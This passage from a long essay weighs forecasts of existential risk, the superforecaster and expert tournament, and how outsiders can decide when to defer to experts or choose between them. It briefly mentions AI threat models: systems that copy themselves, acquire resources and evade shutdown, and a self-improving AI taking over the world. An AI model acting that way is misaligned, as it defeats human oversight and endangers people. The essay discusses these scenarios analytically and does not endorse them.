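Participants first made their own forecasts and then worked in teams, exchanging written reasons and revising their numbers. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations. They couldn't pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for the long-range questions they rewarded those who best predicted what other participants would say. The organisers defined extinction as a human population below 5,000.

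The table compares Ord's figures with median forecasts from Hadshar's post and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and its comments. His estimates cover the period to 2120 and all existential catastrophes, not only extinction, so they should be somewhat higher.

| Danger | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Domain experts, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe |
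|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | – | 0.01% |
| Other natural dangers | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

For engineered pathogens, Ord's estimate is 330 times the superforecasters', a far larger gap than the factor of three he allows for. The superforecasters' figures for individual causes add up to less than half of their 1 per cent for all causes. They may have had other dangers in mind, but medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the total. Superforecasters and experts were closer on lesser disasters. For an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the medians were 9 per cent for superforecasters and 20 per cent for experts.

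The forecasts behind those medians vary enormously within each group. In the raw data, the highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Among AI experts, forecasts for 2030 ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. titotal compares this with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who has no idea still knows that the answer lies between perhaps ten thousand and a billion, so a guess can miss by only about five orders of magnitude, whereas a very small probability has no such lower limit.

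The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it gave the same group examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million. A member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect on experts and superforecasters, who know more about the subject or are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it, and even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

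#### Why arguing changed so little

Neither side changed the other's views much in four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely when it would take longer for them to be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and overestimated other people's long-term forecasts.

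In comments on the announcement, participants offered more ordinary explanations for the lack of agreement. They said that replies often took more than a week, by which time people had forgotten the details, and that most team-mates were identified only by anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The disagreement might therefore only mean that the discussion was poor.

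The Forecasting Research Institute studied 22 people who disagreed about AI and who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Karger says in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the two sides largely understood each other's arguments by the end but still hardly converged.

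The study also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups' estimates closer together. The answer to the best one was expected to close about one percentage point of the initial 25-point gap. One reason is that the sceptics thought the most worrying developments very unlikely. They would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent if independent testers concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But they saw only about a 1 per cent chance of this, so on average they expected it to add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to their estimate.

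Part of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Very bad outcomes included a collapse in population and wellbeing as well as extinction. The tournament shows a similar pattern. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but the ratio fell to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100.

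#### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
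|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

But they overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply predicting no change or extending existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

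People who had forecast the short term well did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. Readers therefore can't yet use a forecaster's record on questions about 2024 to decide which forecast for 2100 to believe. More questions resolve in 2030, and the institute has announced a panel that will follow experts' predictions of AI progress over time.

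Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by then at 0.38 per cent, and the experts put it at 3 per cent. If humanity survives, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, because they gave survival a 99.62 per cent chance and the experts gave it 97 per cent. Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

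The rewards for predicting other people's answers were meant to provide an earlier test. The best-scoring 20 per cent of superforecasters on this test gave a median probability of 0.088 per cent for extinction by AI, and the best-scoring 20 per cent of experts gave 0.24 per cent, both well below the medians for their whole groups. But superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so the test may have measured how well they knew each other.

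### Ranking threats can exaggerate the worst one

When an analyst ranks threats by estimated probability, errors in the estimates need not cancel out. Suppose ten threats each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and the analyst's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The largest overestimate will usually be by a factor of about 30, which puts that threat at the top of the list with an estimated probability of about 1 in 300, although it is no more likely than the others. Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*. It can occur even when the estimates are unbiased, if the errors are large and people pay most attention to the top of the list.

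titotal simulated the effect for existential risks in June 2026. Each run draws 100 threats and multiplies each true probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a size based on the spread in expert surveys. The threat that came out on top was typically overestimated by a factor of more than 50,000. A reader can check roughly where this comes from. The largest of 100 random errors is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which here means five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. With only ten threats, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 1,000, as the simulation does.

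The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumed distribution of true probabilities. It places 90 per cent of threats between one in ten million and one in a million, and only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1 per cent. Under those assumptions, any estimate of 5 per cent is almost certainly a mistake, whether or not anyone has ranked it. titotal defends the distribution on the grounds that the sizes of earthquakes, wars and many other disasters follow similar curves, but concedes that this is where the argument is most likely to fail. Those curves compare large and small disasters of one type, whereas the model compares different types of danger. Someone with specific reasons to think advanced AI is dangerous will not accept that it is a random draw from such a distribution.

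The curse is still a good reason to lower the top estimate on a list, and to lower it further when the evidence is weaker. But readers can't work out how much to lower it without an independent estimate of the typical error. The adjustment also doesn't fully apply to someone who assesses a single danger without comparing it with others, although they may have heard of that danger because somebody else ranked it first.

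### Whether policy can do without the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify such an estimate. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no set of similar cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physical theory and observations, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that nobody has shown any skill at judging events of this kind.

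Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual scoring methods barely penalise people who exaggerate small risks. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million will almost always lose only 0.0001 points, while someone who always answers 50 per cent loses 0.25 points each time. A forecaster could therefore overstate every rare danger ten-thousandfold and keep an excellent record. They also argue that a government needs reasons its citizens can examine before it imposes costly restrictions on them, and that a private hunch expressed as a percentage is not such a reason.

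Karger replies that decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts. In the interview, he points out that people who hold a hearing on AI risk already assume the risk is large enough to discuss. Publishing a figure lets others say whether they are more or less worried, and why. This is a good reason to state numbers, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn that a wrong or overconfident probability can lead to a worse result than having none. They also point out that different uses need different degrees of accuracy. An insurer needs the actual probability, while an official choosing between two dangers may only need to know which is more likely.

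How accurate the number has to be also depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a country of 340 million people values each life at $10 million, and a programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Counting only its present citizens, the programme is worth its cost if

probability × 0.1 × 340 million × $10 million > cost

At a cost of $34 billion, the programme is worth funding only if the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI and the experts' 3 per cent are both well above that, so an official who trusted either group would reach the same decision. A government that refuses the programme is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 10,000, or as if the programme wouldn't work, even if it never states a probability.

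If the cost is $3.4 trillion, the threshold rises to 1 per cent, which lies between the two medians. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, because the decision now depends on which group is right, and neither the tournament nor its first results could settle that. Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the difficulty, since accepting or rejecting the policy still implies a view about whether the risk is above or below 1 per cent.

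## When is it more reasonable to defer than to judge for oneself?

A reader who can't settle a question, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction, can defer to someone else, form an opinion anyway, or leave the question open. Descartes, Locke and Kant urged people to think for themselves. The main argument against their advice is that one person can hold only a little of the evidence behind what people collectively know.

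In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example of a particle physics article with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted, and one group spent 60 person-years on its third of the analysis. Many of the authors didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require.

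Hardwig concludes that a person can have good reasons for a belief without having any evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think that someone else has done the necessary work and has the evidence. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a modern society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

He concludes that a *novice*, a person who lacks the training to judge the disputed question directly, may raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether those objections are any good. The novice may have to accept the experts' verdict while still finding an objection convincing. A novice can reasonably refuse to defer mainly when an expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues.

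Hardwig argues that experts are less likely to be mistaken when a question requires sustained inquiry and such inquiry is an effective way to answer it. Measuring the expansion of space meets both conditions. People who estimate the chance of extinction by AI may have studied the subject for years, but nobody has shown that such study makes their estimates more accurate. These experts also disagree with one another. Hardwig grants that a novice then has no method for deciding what to believe, and should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, decide on an admittedly nonrational basis.

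### What goes wrong when novices investigate

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that novices who investigate expert questions often end up knowing less than before. *Do your own research!* (Levy, 2022) describes two ways this can happen: they may be misled into a false belief, or they may keep a true belief but collect so many objections they can't answer that they no longer have good grounds for it. Training in a neighbouring field offers little protection, since an expert in cognitive neuroscience may be unable to assess claims about how the brain develops.

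Levy concedes that experts are wrong more often than people used to think, as psychologists and others discovered when they failed to replicate many published findings. But he replies that novices working alone would rarely have done better. He recommends *shallow research*, which means reading reliable sources written for non-specialists to find out whom to believe. This is a careful way of deferring, and so is much of what people call checking.

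*Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) explains why novices find it hard to notice when they are out of their depth. It describes someone who looks at a wet window to find out whether it is raining. The method works well unless a neighbour's sprinkler often sprays the glass. A person who knows about the sprinkler can go outside and look, but a person who doesn't will make mistakes without any reason to suspect them. Training teaches people about such sources of error in their own field.

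A little experience can make people overconfident. In a study by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, participants diagnosed imaginary patients from symptoms that were informative but never conclusive. They began cautiously, but after a few cases their confidence rose far above their accuracy, because they had built a theory on very little data. More research doesn't always correct such a theory. Amateur geometers have spent decades trying to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, although a nineteenth-century mathematician proved this impossible.

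A reader can quickly confirm that they have reproduced Ord's radius for the affectable universe or found a dropped zero in Thorstad's table, but they can't quickly check a forecast for 2100. Success with the arithmetic can tempt them to trust their own forecasts, though it is little evidence of skill at forecasting.

#### Five experiments on searching online

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested the common advice to look up a doubtful story. In their first experiment, 3,006 Americans rated popular news articles less than 48 hours old. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before answering. They classed each article as either true or false/misleading, based on the most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers.

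Searching made people about 19 per cent more likely to believe a false story. Four further experiments produced the same effect. The table gives the change in the share of ratings that called a story true, in percentage points:

| Experiment | False stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new stories | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1* |
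| 3. As 2, with the same stories months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with stories about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5. Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

*Not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of the people who had correctly called a story false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to false. But searching also raised belief in true stories, and in the first and fifth experiments it did so by more than it raised belief in false ones. Overall, searching made people more likely to believe what they had read, whether or not it was true.

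The fifth experiment suggests why. A browser extension recorded what participants typed into Google and what came back. People whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites became more likely to believe the false story, while people who saw only very reliable sites did not. The researchers didn't assign the search results at random, so this comparison can't prove that poor results caused the false beliefs. The wording of a search made a large difference to its results. One false article warned of an "engineered famine", and 63 per cent of searches using that phrase returned at least one unreliable site. Searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" returned none.

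The effect of wording may carry over in a milder form to technical arguments about the far future, although these differ greatly from popular news stories, and a calculation differs greatly from a web search. Someone who searches for "cosmic endowment" is likely to find pages by people who already take the idea seriously. Those pages may be accurate and still leave out the best objections.

### How much of one's own opinion to keep

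Philosophers who favour deference disagree about what should happen to the reader's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski defends *pre-emption*, the view that an authority's belief should replace those reasons. Others, including Jennifer Lackey, hold the *total evidence* view, that expert testimony is one more piece of evidence to be weighed with everything else the reader knows.

The best argument for pre-emption, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. Suppose an expert answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a reader answers 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. A reader who always defers gets 90 right, while one who sides with the expert in a random half of the disagreements gets 80.

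Lackey objects that a reader could defer except when certain that the expert is wrong. Someone who could pick out the seven questions that the expert gets wrong and the reader gets right would score 97, compared with the expert's 90. Defenders of pre-emption, the view that an expert's judgment should replace the reader's own, answer that such a reader is the better judge of those seven questions, so the expert was never an authority on them. This reply saves pre-emption, but readers then have to ask who is better placed to judge each particular claim.

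In a well-known example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The patient may be 99 per cent sure that the doctor knows more about medicine, but they are even surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. They should therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority on this prescription. In doing so, they use their own evidence to decide whether to defer at all, which is much of what they would do under the total evidence view.

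The two views can be compared more exactly if beliefs come in degrees and the only aim is accuracy. Let t be the reader's confidence that the expert is the better judge. On one accuracy-based model of deference, the reader should move to a weighted average:

new probability = t × expert's probability + (1 − t) × reader's own probability

Suppose a reader puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 per cent and then learns that Ord puts it at 10 per cent. Pre-emption tells the reader to adopt 10 per cent if Ord seems the better judge and to stay at 1 per cent otherwise. (Zagzebski wrote about belief rather than degrees of belief, so this is a translation.) The weighted average, which is one way to use all the evidence, gives different answers unless the reader is certain:

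| Confidence that Ord is the better judge | Pre-emption | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 1% | 3.7% |

People are almost never certain that someone else is the better judge, so this model mostly supports the total evidence view. The choice of view hardly matters for a doctor's or physicist's judgments, because t is close to 1 there, but it matters a lot for estimates of extinction risk.

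Slight trust in an alarming expert also changes the average far more, in proportion, than slight trust in a reassuring one. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ord is the better judge, ends up at 1 per cent, which is ten thousand times the original figure. Someone who starts at 10 per cent and gives the same weight to an expert who says one in a million only falls to 9 per cent. Anyone who uses the formula this way needs a good reason for the 10 per cent weight, not just a wish to be open-minded.

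The model also assumes that the expert already has the reader's evidence. If the reader knows something the expert has missed, it is better to ask what the expert would conclude after learning it. Evidence the expert has already considered should not shift the average, because that would count it twice.

### What a reader gains by judging

Working through an argument can still be worthwhile. Levy's own main reason for doing so is *understanding*, the ability to explain why something is so and to say what would follow if the facts were different. For example, a reader who has done the integral for the radius of the affectable universe, rather than only being told that it is 16.5 billion light years, can also say what happens to the radius if dark energy weakens.

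Understanding helps people respond to new objections, but it doesn't guarantee true beliefs. Levy points out that someone who believes the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job may be able to explain the official account better than most people who accept it. Winokur (2025), in *Inquiring for yourself for others*, says that novices who investigate carefully can also benefit the people around them, who may learn from their example when to ask for evidence or double-check an answer.

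Independent judgement also catches mistakes. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) argue that a society has reliable sources of information only if many of its members question authorities. They are replying to Levy's book *Bad Beliefs*, which they read as a defence of uncritical deference. One of their examples, taken from Levy's book, concerns nineteenth-century explorers who ignored indigenous people's life-saving advice about diet. The explorers readily deferred to their own society on navigation and much else, but they made the mistake of deferring only to people like themselves.

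Levy (2025) replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that he never recommended uncritical deference. He thinks people already filter what they hear for plausibility and signs of dishonesty. In his view, they should still be "very, very slow" to decide that the experts are wrong, should never do so without consulting others with expertise, and should dissent mainly within their own specialities.

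Thorstad's objection to Bostrom fits this advice well, because a professional philosopher was criticising a philosophical argument. The advice doesn't fit the dropped zero in Thorstad's own table, because asking a biosecurity specialist before pointing out the error would have added nothing. Levy's rule is too strict for steps that need no special training, and arguments about existential risk contain quite a few such steps.

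### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

By Yudkowsky's principle, the probability of a claim given the argument for it should be the same whoever is speaking. *Argument Screens Off Authority* also puts numbers on the case in which the speakers give no reasons. The listener then gives the claim about rocks a 90 per cent chance of being true if it comes from the geologist and 10 per cent if it comes from the delinquent. The argument closes this gap of 80 points only for a listener who grasps the *whole* of it. Imagine an argument with ten steps, all of which must hold. A reader has confirmed eight of them and can't assess the other two. Suppose that each unchecked step has a 95 per cent chance of being right if a respected expert wrote it, and 60 per cent if a stranger did. The chance that the argument is sound is then

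0.95² = 90 per cent for the expert, and 0.60² = 36 per cent for the stranger

After the reader has checked eight of the argument's ten steps, the author's name still makes a difference of 54 points. The name stops mattering only when the reader has confirmed all ten steps and knows that nothing relevant is missing. The short online note *Epistemic deference* sets a higher standard, because its "full story" also includes the reasoning behind other people's positions.

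The same note suggests a compromise in which the reader picks some parts of an argument at random and checks those thoroughly. If three of an argument's 20 steps are faulty, a reader who checks five at random has a 60 per cent chance of picking at least one faulty step. If only one step is faulty, the chance is 25 per cent. The reader must also be able to recognise a fault, so the method works for calculations and citations but much less well for judgements.

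Someone who has calculated how far a civilisation could reach learns almost nothing more from the fact that Ord did the calculation too, so screening off very nearly holds in this case. They still defer on the physics, but to physicists and astronomers, whose results many other people have tested.

A reader who has only a bare probability of catastrophe, such as "1 in 10", has no argument to assess and can give the number only as much weight as they give its author. Reading *The Precipice* helps only in part, since the book doesn't contain everything behind Ord's figures. Carlsmith's chain of steps is an intermediate case, because readers can check the multiplication but each probability is still Carlsmith's judgement.

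Being unable to check a probability is not a sufficient reason to defer on it. The geologist's word justifies 90 per cent confidence because geologists are usually right about rocks, but nobody has a record of being right about human extinction. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Levy discusses fields in which experts get little feedback and forecast no better than other people. He thinks ordinary readers can learn to give expert judgements in such fields little credit, though he adds that they would probably do no worse by deferring than by relying on their own judgement. That may well be true, but it is a weak reason to defer. A reader can also keep a wide range instead of adopting a single figure.

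### Investigating without trusting the result

As a compromise, Levy suggests that novices investigate in order to understand, but expect their own results to be unreliable. He compares this *exploratory inquiry* to a school physics lesson. When pupils test Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it, they often get the wrong answer. They assume that they made a mistake, not that the law is false, and they still learn something about springs.

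The reach calculation is a good place to practise this. A reader whose spreadsheet stops when distances have doubled will get a radius of about 7.9 billion light years. They should look for a mistake in the spreadsheet before concluding that the cosmology is wrong, and finding it will teach them how much of the journey happens after that point.

Levy calls this attitude dogmatic, but he allows that enough failures of enough different kinds can count against the experts. A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could work. Suppose the experts are 99 per cent likely to be right. A novice's attempt to confirm their view fails 30 per cent of the time if they are right and 90 per cent of the time if they are wrong. Each failure then divides the odds in the experts' favour by three:

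| Failed attempts | Chance that the experts are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 29% |

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Five attempts that repeat the same misunderstanding count as one, which is why Levy asks for variety and advises people to consult others before they begin to doubt. The table also shows a tension in his account. He writes that apparently good evidence against the experts should not reduce a novice's confidence, but if five failures can justify doubt, the first must justify some doubt too.

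The starting figure of 99 per cent needs to be justified. Levy's warnings concern subjects that many different experts have already examined closely. The standard model of cosmology is one, even though physicists now argue about part of it. The value of reducing extinction risk had received much less scrutiny by 2013, when Bostrom published his calculation. A reader who then worked out that constant risk reduces Bostrom's hundred million lives to about fifty would have had good reason to check the algebra for mistakes and then show it to a philosopher or a mathematician, but much less reason to assume that specialists already had an answer.

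## How can an outsider choose between experts who disagree?

When experts disagree, a reader can't decide what to believe just by deferring to them. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38 per cent and Ord puts it at 10 per cent, while Eliezer Yudkowsky has written since 2022 as though a catastrophe were almost certain. A reader who can't judge the reasoning behind these views can only compare the people who hold them.

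Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinion of their own that they would trust to decide the matter. The novice resembles a juror who didn't see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do the same for experts:

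- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the institutions that awarded their degrees
- interests and biases that could distort their views
- their track records

### Statements that outsiders can check later

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if outsiders can tell too. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, only someone with specialist knowledge could assess the claim that there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner may not know what is wrong with it, but can tell whether it works after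 the repair.

Someone who is repeatedly right about a subject probably knows something about it that a novice doesn't, especially if each question had many possible answers. A doctor who picks one effective medicine out of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. Goldman therefore thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. They can also give the novice reason to trust people whom proven experts have trained or recommended.

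Outsiders can never usefully check estimates of the probability of extinction, because humanity's survival would be only weak evidence for a low estimate over a high one. They can score forecasts about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as when AI systems will reach some level of ability or how much computing power they will need. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on such forecasts did not indicate whose long-term estimates to believe.

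### Arguments, allies, credentials and interests

A novice can follow an expert's argument and accept its conclusion because the premises are true and support it, as a reader can with Thorstad's algebra. They can also watch how the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't assess the rebuttals. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide to expertise, since well-coached witnesses give them too.

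Much of the debate about existential risk takes place on blogs and forums, so outsiders can easily see who has answered whom. But this does little to help them choose between experts, because nearly everyone answers. Ord replied to Thorstad, Thorstad replied to Richard Yetter Chappell, and Chappell replied again. Multiplying the numbers shows that a one-in-a-million chance of a long future is not enough to support Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives, which a count of unanswered objections would not have shown.

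The majority view depends on which group a reader asks, since the tournament's experts thought extinction by AI much more likely than its superforecasters did. Goldman doesn't think numbers should decide such cases anyway. He would not advise a novice to believe creationist scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. A majority is evidence only to the extent that its members reached their opinions independently, and many specialists in existential risk have read the same few books and worked at the same few institutions.

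Credentials are hard to use because the field is young and its members come from many disciplines. Bostrom and Ord are philosophers, Hanson is an economist, and Yudkowsky has no traditional academic credentials. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) ranks people who make scientific claims, from laypeople at the bottom, through people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field and active researchers, to the field's leaders at the top.

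To use the ladder, a reader must first decide which field the question belongs to. If AI catastrophe is a question for computer science, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rank high and Ord ranks low. If it is a question for the study of existential risk, Ord ranks near the top and Narayanan and Kapoor are outsiders. Yudkowsky could go on the bottom rung because he has no degree, or on the top one because he helped found the subject. The ladder works well for climate science, where people largely agree on what training is relevant.

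Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, so the gap does not necessarily mean that anyone lied.

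Experts on both sides of the existential-risk debate can benefit from the views they hold. Many researchers depend on philanthropists who already think the danger is serious, and a researcher who found it negligible would undermine the case for their own job. Critics who work in computer science may want to protect their field from regulation, and a philosopher can build a reputation by refuting a famous argument. A view that goes against its holder's interests is therefore more informative than one that serves them. Thorstad criticised the case for longtermism while working at the institute that had published it, so loyalty to colleagues can't explain the criticism, although ambition might.

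A bias that affects a whole field is harder for a novice to see. People who consider extinction very unlikely seldom make a career of studying it. A poll of specialists would therefore probably lean towards high estimates even if they all answered honestly.

### Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, examined Yudkowsky's past predictions in detail. The review was prompted by an essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel, who also works on risks from AI, noticed that the essay caused a great stir although it contained no substantial new arguments, and concluded that many readers were responding to who had written it. Yudkowsky had not asked readers to defer to him, and has often warned people against deferring too much.

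Garfinkel gives six examples. The table shows five of them, and the last column says who could confirm Garfinkel's verdict.

| Date | Yudkowsky's view | Garfinkel's verdict | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology, the atom-by-atom construction of machines, would probably arrive by 2010 and by default cause extinction | Wrong | Anyone |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong | Anyone |
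| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would have a key insight, and their AI would improve itself and quickly take over the world | Very overconfident | Anyone, in part |
| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | Overconfident | Specialists |
| 2016 | A theorem about rational choice strongly supports the case for AI risk | Overconfident | Specialists |

Sixth, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken this record into account. Yudkowsky had disavowed his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel thought the disavowal mainly explained why Yudkowsky had been slow to worry about AI.

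Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky's track record is "at best fairly mixed" and shows a tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. He therefore argues that people should defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the existential risk from AI no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of that risk at the time was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage for this century.

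The examples a novice can check are also the oldest. Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999, and a forecast he made then is weak evidence about his judgement at 42. The later examples are better evidence, but to use them a novice would have to know whether the arguments of the time had serious gaps, and specialists disagree about that.

Garfinkel writes that in the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. But in the quotation in Garfinkel's footnote, Yudkowsky said the figure "doesn't sound right" except for the very last stage, and that the AI would first need some number of years to reach a critical point. The 2001 forecast also came with a warning that it was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. A reader can notice both qualifications without knowing anything about AI.

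#### Objections about the choice of cases

Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. The examples therefore show what sort of mistake Yudkowsky has made, but not how often he makes it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 forecasts with 90 per cent confidence in each will get about ten wrong, and a critic could list only those.

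Goldman's novice also needs two track records to compare, and Garfinkel supplies only one. He makes no claim about his own. Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data has held up better, but Garfinkel mentions that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

Another critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. The old forecast also closely resembles the current one, so it is more relevant than an opinion on another subject would be. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open how much a reader should discount the old forecast because of the forecaster's age.

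The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the method because people who break new ground make big claims, some of which fail, while cautious people keep a clean record by saying little. He expected a mixed record from anyone who is early to a subject, and considered Yudkowsky one of the best thinkers on this one. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. The effective altruism movement had shifted strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which Ngo considered better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

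Garfinkel answered that an original thinker is not necessarily a reliable judge of probabilities. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best person to ask whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have adopted it before there was enough evidence. Ngo's point about the movement is also weaker than it looks, because people who moved towards Yudkowsky's views by deferring to him are not evidence that he was right.

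Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave an example in which the exact probability matters a great deal. Work against engineered pandemics can prevent extinction only if AI doesn't cause it anyway. If the chance of extinction by AI is 50 per cent, this work keeps half its value. If the chance is 99.99 per cent, it keeps a ten-thousandth, 5,000 times less. Ngo replied that nobody should put one person's probability into such a calculation, and that a funder should instead work out what to do under each expert's general outlook and divide the resources between those options. Shah pointed out that the funder would still have to decide how much to give each outlook. Lowering Yudkowsky's share from 50 to 30 per cent would move a fifth of all the money. A novice using Ngo's method would therefore weight outlooks instead of probabilities, but would still need some way of setting the weights.

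#### Second thoughts

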